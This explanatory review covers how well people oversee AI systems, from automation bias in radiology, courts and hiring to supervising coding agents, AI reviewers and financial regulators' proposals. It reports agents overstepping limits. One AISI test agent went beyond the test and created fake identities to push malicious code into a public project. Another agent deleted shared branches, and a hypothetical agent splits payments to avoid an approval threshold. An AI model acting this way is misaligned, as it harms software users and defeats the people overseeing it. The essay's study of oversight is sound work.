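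Feedback can strengthen the effect. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people who were told after each case whether they were right often became more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. But people became more willing to report targets when long stretches with few targets and no feedback were broken up by short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback, and they remained more willing during the long stretches. An agency could try something similar with practice claims.

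Practice for human overseers should probably be separate from live work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks, warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Rare errors also weaken the financial incentive to check. Suppose an employer pays a clerk a bonus whenever the final decision is right, and careful checking raises the share of errors caught from zero to 40%. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, checking makes a right decision 2 percentage points more likely, leaving wrongful overrides aside. The bonus then has to be at least 50 times the amount that would compensate the clerk for the effort. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has to be at least 500 times that amount. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends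 only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension and concludes that a firm may have to accept a lower-quality AI to keep the people who work with it attentive. Another option is to target rewards better. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment should add most improved the team's results, but people completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could also make them rely less on the AI where it was clearly better.

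### Automation bias and lost vigilance

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission occurs when the head-scan software doesn't flag a bleed and the radiologist therefore doesn't look properly and misses it. An error of commission occurs when the software marks a harmless shadow as a bleed and the radiologist reports one despite good evidence against it on the scan. In both cases the radiologist fails to correct the software's mistake, so automation bias lowers the catch rate.

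The bias can start as a sensible way to save time. A radiologist with a long list of scans learns that the software is usually right and checks it less. For months nothing bad happens, or nobody hears about it, and the radiologist checks even less. Sterz and colleagues cite the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who called this "learned carelessness". Good intentions at the start don't protect against it, because each skipped check that causes no known harm makes checking seem less necessary.

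Gan and Gan report that Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well. The bias can persist after training, but Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about exercises in which people see the system's actual errors. They acknowledge that results have been inconsistent. Such exercises seem more promising than a warning because they at least show people what to look for.

Loss of vigilance is a separate problem that affects even people who don't trust the machine. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that monitoring has to be automated with an alarm, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. The traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people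 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Lost skill and situational awareness

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators in practice, yet still relies on them to take over when the machine fails. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may have lost the necessary skills, and a failure demands more skill than usual. She argued that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people retain this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

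Situational awareness, the overseer's knowledge of what is happening now, can disappear much faster than skill. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automated system doesn't get that preparation time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the person approving an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and loses track of how it was done.

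Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can weaken doctors' skills. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at several centres. After the centres introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could explain some of the drop.

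An organisation can also knowingly let its staff's skills decline. In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee the loss and weigh it against the cost of practice. With the best automated checker in the model, staff and checker together detect 99.3% of errors, so managers stop routine practice. If the checker then fails, staff detect only 21.5%. With a less informative checker, managers continue the practice, and staff detect 75% after a failure. These figures are from a simulation, but the incentive is realistic, because a manager who judges staff only while the checker is running would have no reason to worry.

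Some regulators require operators to keep practising. Gan and Gan note that US reactor operators have to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and that airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers but doesn't specify how those overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

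### Time pressure and distrust

An overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning has to rely on what they already know. If the software is usually right, the quickest reasonable guess is that it is right again, so time pressure reinforces automation bias. With even less time, the overseer loses causal power because they can't override the software in time. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

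Distrust, by contrast, raises the wrongful-override rate. Suppose the head-scan software marks an obvious imaging fault as a bleed, a mistake no trainee would make. The radiologist then trusts the software less on every scan, including the kinds it reads better than people do, and overrules some correct outputs.

People can also distrust software before it has made any mistake. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people underestimate accurate systems even after seeing the statistics, and reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. It also suggests that people who are legally responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and feel that simply agreeing with the software would be wrong. A law that requires a real human decision may strengthen that feeling.

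Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She thought this showed how much people value their skills. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer too.

In-Mind recommends telling users which kinds of cases the system handles well and which badly. A radiologist who knew that the software was prone to errors on scans with imaging faults could ignore its alerts on those scans and still take its other alerts seriously.

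## How well people catch the errors of decision-support systems

The benefits clerk in the earlier examples caught 40% of the software's errors, but that figure was illustrative. To measure real catch rates, researchers give professionals advice from a system whose errors the researchers know. The results vary widely. When the advice was wrong, some radiologists got only a fifth of cases right, while a group of clinicians reading knee scans got two-thirds right.

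### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), it first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To simulate a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received a small sum, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back.

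The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

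The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals earned no more than the people who chose alone, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning.

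Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The experiment didn't test the generic AI deciding alone, but the professionals ignored its advice so often that they probably discriminated less than it would have unsupervised. They ignored the fair AI just as often, however, so they weren't picking out the bad advice.

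The professionals also had little to contribute, because they saw the same six characteristics that the generic AI used and never learned whether their choices had worked out. The 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops complained about the lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. An employer that relies on such people to prevent discrimination would have to make clear that this is part of their job.

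### Doctors who get bad advice

In medical experiments there is usually a right answer, so errors are easier to count. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers call all 48 physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

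The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than people did without it. The researchers could measure how people did without the AI because half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly as the AI got worse, so these participants could still do the task, but they changed many right answers to wrong ones.

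Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. This is striking because an AI that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as useful as one that is always right, provided the user notices and reverses its answers. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. However, real systems rarely fail this quickly. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block as an extra clue, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors.

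Clinicians did much better in an experiment on knee scans. A team at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a ruptured ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without. Half the clinicians started with the AI, and everyone waited 14 days between the two rounds. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The team's figures imply that the AI alone would have scored about 91%, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

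The same figures give real values for the break-even condition. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. They wrongly overruled only 0.7% of its correct diagnoses, so they corrected about ten times as many errors as they added.

Even so, the AI did some harm. Without it, the clinicians got about 77% of those same difficult readings right. Of the 290 mistakes they made with the AI, 132 were on scans they had diagnosed correctly without it. Clinicians who weren't specialists in sports medicine gained the most from the AI, but it also misled them the most. All 20 clinicians the team interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. The task was narrow, with no patients to examine, and two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

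Experiments on mammograms have produced lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In another, covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a University of Nottingham team tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast-screening service as they looked for cancers. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to flag was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

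| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing knee scans | 9% of readings | 67% |
| Classifying heart sounds, last block | Every recording | 58% |
| Rating mammograms | 12 of 40 | 20% for inexperienced readers, 46% for the most experienced |
| Finding cancers that the AI had missed | Deliberately more often than in practice | 39% |

These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary work, where errors are rarer and less expected. But mistakes in a laboratory don't hurt anyone, so participants may have been less careful than usual.

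AI can still improve results if it is rarely wrong. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers that emerged between screening rounds was no higher. The trial is strong evidence for combining readers with AI, but it didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the readers caught.

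### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better, which is what one would expect if people overrule a strong system too often.

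The benchmark is demanding because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its AI will do better. Doctors and AI together can also do worse than the AI alone but still better than the doctors alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work by using AI agents to find new experiments and extract their results. Its October 2026 estimate is a loss of 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so the difference doesn't show that combinations have become worse, though better AI would probably push the figure in that direction.

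People using an AI system can perform much worse than the system does alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Economists found a similar failure in an experiment with professional radiologists, whose performance didn't improve on average when they were given AI predictions. The economists attributed this to how the radiologists used the predictions. They gave them too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own information, even though the AI had analyzed the same image. The economists concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

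### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Doctors need some skill of their own to catch an AI's errors, and the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier suggested that they might lose it, since unaided detection fell after AI was introduced. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced Polish doctors, but it covered only the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

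Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors with a much heavier workload might miss more growths whether or not they had used AI.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors,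 the rate barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on some patients when they performed the procedures without it, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gave up AI for good than for one whose AI failed without warning, because doctors at the second hospital would have been relying on the AI until it failed. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

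Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with it scored better on quality measures in their later work, but the study included only six doctors.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

Studies of courts and public agencies have the advantage of examining real decisions, though most are older than the recent medical trials. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia after judges began to receive scores for defendants' risk of reoffending. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who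 are more likely to reoffend. Those overrides made sentences match the predictions less closely, but they weren't necessarily mistakes, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that bail judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same moderate risk level.

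*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

The best-known success comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores calls to a child-abuse hotline and staff decide which to investigate. A fault caused the software to display the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the software should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

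Staff had evidence besides the scores, because they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. The study shows that they resisted many faulty scores, although it can't show that their decisions protected more children.

### Which remedies work

One common proposal is to have the system explain its output. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a 2023 experiment in which deliberately biased predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment also had explanations, which showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging study in which explanations helped less experienced readers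 more than others. Sánchez warns that most explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping anyone spot an error.

Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from making people decide before they see the AI's answer, though they had expected it to help. Deciding first should prevent anchoring, but in the last block, participants who did so got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first may still be worthwhile as a way to keep doctors in practice, though it takes more time.

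Giving people feedback on their own and the AI's accuracy has also had disappointing results so far. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans, first alone and then with the AI's help. Before a second round, the researchers told them how accurate they had been alone and with the AI, and how accurate the AI had been by itself. In both rounds, radiologists were more accurate with the AI than alone, but still less accurate than the AI by itself, and the feedback made no significant difference.

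The evidence on whether training helps is incomplete. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The bad advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points after adjustment. Training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without it.

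Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), an early experiment on a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (2023) tested a milder version in a hiring task. People checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. The Joint Research Centre paid people for good outcomes, but they still ignored advice that would have earned them more. However, they couldn't learn from the outcomes because they never saw them during the task.

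Another approach is to change what the AI shows. The Beijing team calculated that withholding the AI's predictions for the 16 knee scans on which it was most likely to mislead would have reduced how often it misled clinicians by about 42%, but their total mistakes by only about 9%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding doubtful predictions helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing every prediction works better when the AI is better than the person.

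The wording of an AI's advice can also matter. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended calling the police, both groups followed its bias. When it only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions remained unbiased. This change in wording is one of the few remedies that worked against a discriminatory system, though the emergencies were fictional.

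### Where human checks worked

In the paper that surveyed oversight laws, Green also concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies call for. The Joint Research Centre experiment and the heart-sound trial support that conclusion, but the Allegheny staff, the knee-scan clinicians and the best tenth of the bail judges don't fit it.

One difference is that successful overseers often had information the system lacked or had misread. Allegheny staff could compare a score with the family's records, and the best judges used facts the algorithm didn't include. In the economists' experiment, radiologists also improved when they received information about the patient beyond the image. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had no such information, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

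Many people in the heart-sound trial reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it, so having better information isn't enough. All they knew about the AI's reliability was a reassuring accuracy figure that no longer applied. The knee-scan clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes, and the software displayed its confidence in each diagnosis. This information may have helped them choose when to overrule the AI, but no experiment has directly compared the two approaches. The information wasn't a complete solution, because the AI misled them most often on the scans where it reported low confidence.

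Whether people catch an error also depends on what kind it is. A screener may notice that a score looks too low for a family with a long history of abuse. But discrimination is often invisible in a single decision, because there may be good reasons to prefer a particular man to a particular woman. The bias shows up only across many decisions.

Individual doctors can struggle to notice that a system performs badly overall, because they see its alerts one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to catch such failures because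 they can monitor results across all patients.

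## How well people supervise AI agents

The radiologists, judges and hotline staff in those studies assessed one output at a time. An AI agent turns a single instruction into a long series of actions, any of which could go wrong. If a shop owner asks an agent to fix a fault in the shop's website, the agent might make forty file edits, run a dozen commands and change the customer database. The owner can't read most of the commands, and even a programmer may misjudge them, because a command that clears out temporary files in one folder could destroy a year's work if the agent runs it in another.

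In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain why testing an agent beforehand and checking its work afterwards aren't enough. Developers design agents to find their own route to a goal, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. A check at the end comes too late if the agent has already made a payment or published a private file. Someone therefore has to check actions as the agent proposes them. That person must keep track of the plan and the steps so far and predict what the next step will do, usually while doing their own work.

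Some harmful actions also look like diligent work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the AI company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To judge the command, an overseer would have had to know what the user wanted as well as what the command did.

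### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before running commands or changing files, which put the user in the loop. In "auto mode", a separate AI reviewer checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, so the user is on the loop at most. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many subscribers in August 2026 and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

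For the main experiment, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

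The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
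| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They refused six, so the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

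This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. They might check more carefully if the reviewer sent them only a few doubtful requests, or they might assume it had already caught anything serious. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This resembles the loss of vigilance that psychologists find in people watching displays where little happens, even though the testers had to keep responding.

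Developers might be more careful with their own projects than the testers were with an artificial one, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the company didn't assign users to a mode at random. Someone working on a live customer database might choose manual approval because mistakes there can do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

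Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers leave it running for longer. The company says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approving actions and approving plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, which is stronger evidence that people had stopped checking.

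Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action.

People may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error. Anthropic also didn't plant dangerous plans to see whether people noticed them. Still, the figures show that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they can answer the question. Users know better than anyone whether a plan is what they want. To judge a permission request, they often need to understand the side effects of a line of code, and they may have already reviewed dozens of requests that day.

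This suggests that people should approve the plan and any step that goes beyond it, while software checks the routine actions. In the earlier example, the agent's plan might include deleting eleven old versions from the shared server. The user could correct that in a few seconds without reading the deletion command.

But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. An agent may depart from even a sensible plan when it hits an obstacle, so a person or an automated monitor still has to compare its actions with the plan as it works.

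### How developers oversee agents at work

Developers already rely heavily on plans, according to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described oversight work at four stages:

- Before giving the agent a task, they restricted what it could do, for instance by listing files it must never delete.
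- They then worked out a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones.
- While it ran, they could watch its actions and stop it, but they rarely did.
- Afterwards, they reviewed the result, which was the stage they discussed most.

Some developers reviewed their agents' code very thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. That seems reasonable, since a fault in a prototype does little damage as long as the agent can't access anything else.

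Developers also took shortcuts to save time. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One developer admitted that he had to trust the agent when it used a software library he didn't know, which is when he was least able to notice a mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is too much work for anyone to check completely. The shortcuts vary in reliability, though. Passing a test is good evidence that the code works if a person wrote the test or reviewed it carefully, but much weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the test, because a misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

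Reviewing an agent's code can also take more effort than reviewing one's own. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size because she hadn't written the code. Each time the developer requested a correction, the agent might alter other parts of the program, so she had to review everything again.

The interviews can't show how many errors these habits let through. They also took place when the developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why so few developers watched the agents work. Agents now run for hours on larger tasks, so developers who don't watch them miss more of their actions.

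### Keeping the overseer alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think training could make the problem worse. Developers of agents often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for producing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to oversee, even if nobody intended that. They predict this effect but don't measure it in a deployed agent.

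Proposed remedies cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work. An agent could group related actions so that a person reviews one complete change instead of twenty fragments. Before an important approval, it could ask the user what assumption the decision rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve.

An employer could also measure attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who missed several would get a break or retraining. Employers might instead use the results to discipline people, and the paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors could also undermine trust in the agent, a danger Bainbridge saw in artificial failures. Telling reviewers straight afterwards that an error was a test should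 help.

People learned to judge the results of search engines, but Mitchell and her co-authors argue that they may not adapt to agents in the same way, because a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts on the user's behalf. Many Claude Code users have already switched off the permission checks.

### A harmful change that a person refused

In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent from inserting malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring agents' hacking ability in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went beyond the test and created fake identities to press the project to approve its code. The project's maintainer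 refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

A student with no role in the project helped the maintainer by examining the code and warning that it was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and that replies from the agent's accounts made him doubt his judgment. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help assess it, and confirmed his first conclusion.

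The student and the maintainer had much better conditions than Anthropic's testers did. They were examining one proposed change, had time to investigate it, and weren't relying on the agent to finish their own work. Checking code from strangers is also a normal part of maintaining public software. An organisation could create similar conditions by having someone independent review an agent's work before it leaves a closed workspace.

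One success doesn't show how often such reviewers succeed, and this one was fairly close. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's staff learned of the activity only when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. AI companies have also disclosed incidents.

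### What financial regulators propose

A bank's agents might handle thousands of payments or trades while a person reads one request. According to the Bank of England's (2026) summary of its discussions with regulated firms in late 2025, participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

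Regulators began to express similar doubts about human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, put more weight on overall accountability. They were discussing generative AI in general, and objected that checking individual outputs doesn't make anyone responsible for the whole process.

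In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) doubted that firms could realistically have a person approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech signalled a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

Breeden also worried about problems that no single firm's overseer could see. If many trading agents react to the same event in the same way, they could together cause a crash even if each stays within its own firm's limits. She suggested that markets might need controls that limit or stop trading everywhere at once, like the circuit breakers exchanges already use when prices fall sharply.

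The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, describes possible limits on a single agent. A firm could require human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task. It could require two people to authorise large transactions, prevent the agent from using payment systems directly, or investigate staff who approve everything. The proposals are voluntary. The FSB still considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.

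Such limits need careful design. Suppose a bank requires approval for payments above £1,000. An agent with a £5,000 bill could split it into six smaller payments, perhaps without intending to avoid the rule. A limit on total daily spending would be harder to get round by accident.

Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported in October that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. This is compatible with Breeden's view, since a person who sees only the riskiest actions has more time for each. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has also been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work handed to AI, including repetitive office tasks.

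IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit in May to help its members supervise AI, including agents. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes it as non-binding and non-prescriptive. According to the software vendor ipushpull, supervisors using the toolkit are expected to identify which of four levels of human oversight a firm uses, ranging from a person making every decision to no human involvement.

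### AI as the routine reviewer

The FSB accepts that AI may have to do some of the continuous monitoring, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that IOSCO's members are already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and that concern is growing about who controls and answers for such systems.

An AI reviewer's practical advantage is that it can examine every risky action without getting tired. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious and deliberately blocks too much. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones. According to Anthropic's engineering account, in tests of an early version the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through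 from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases.

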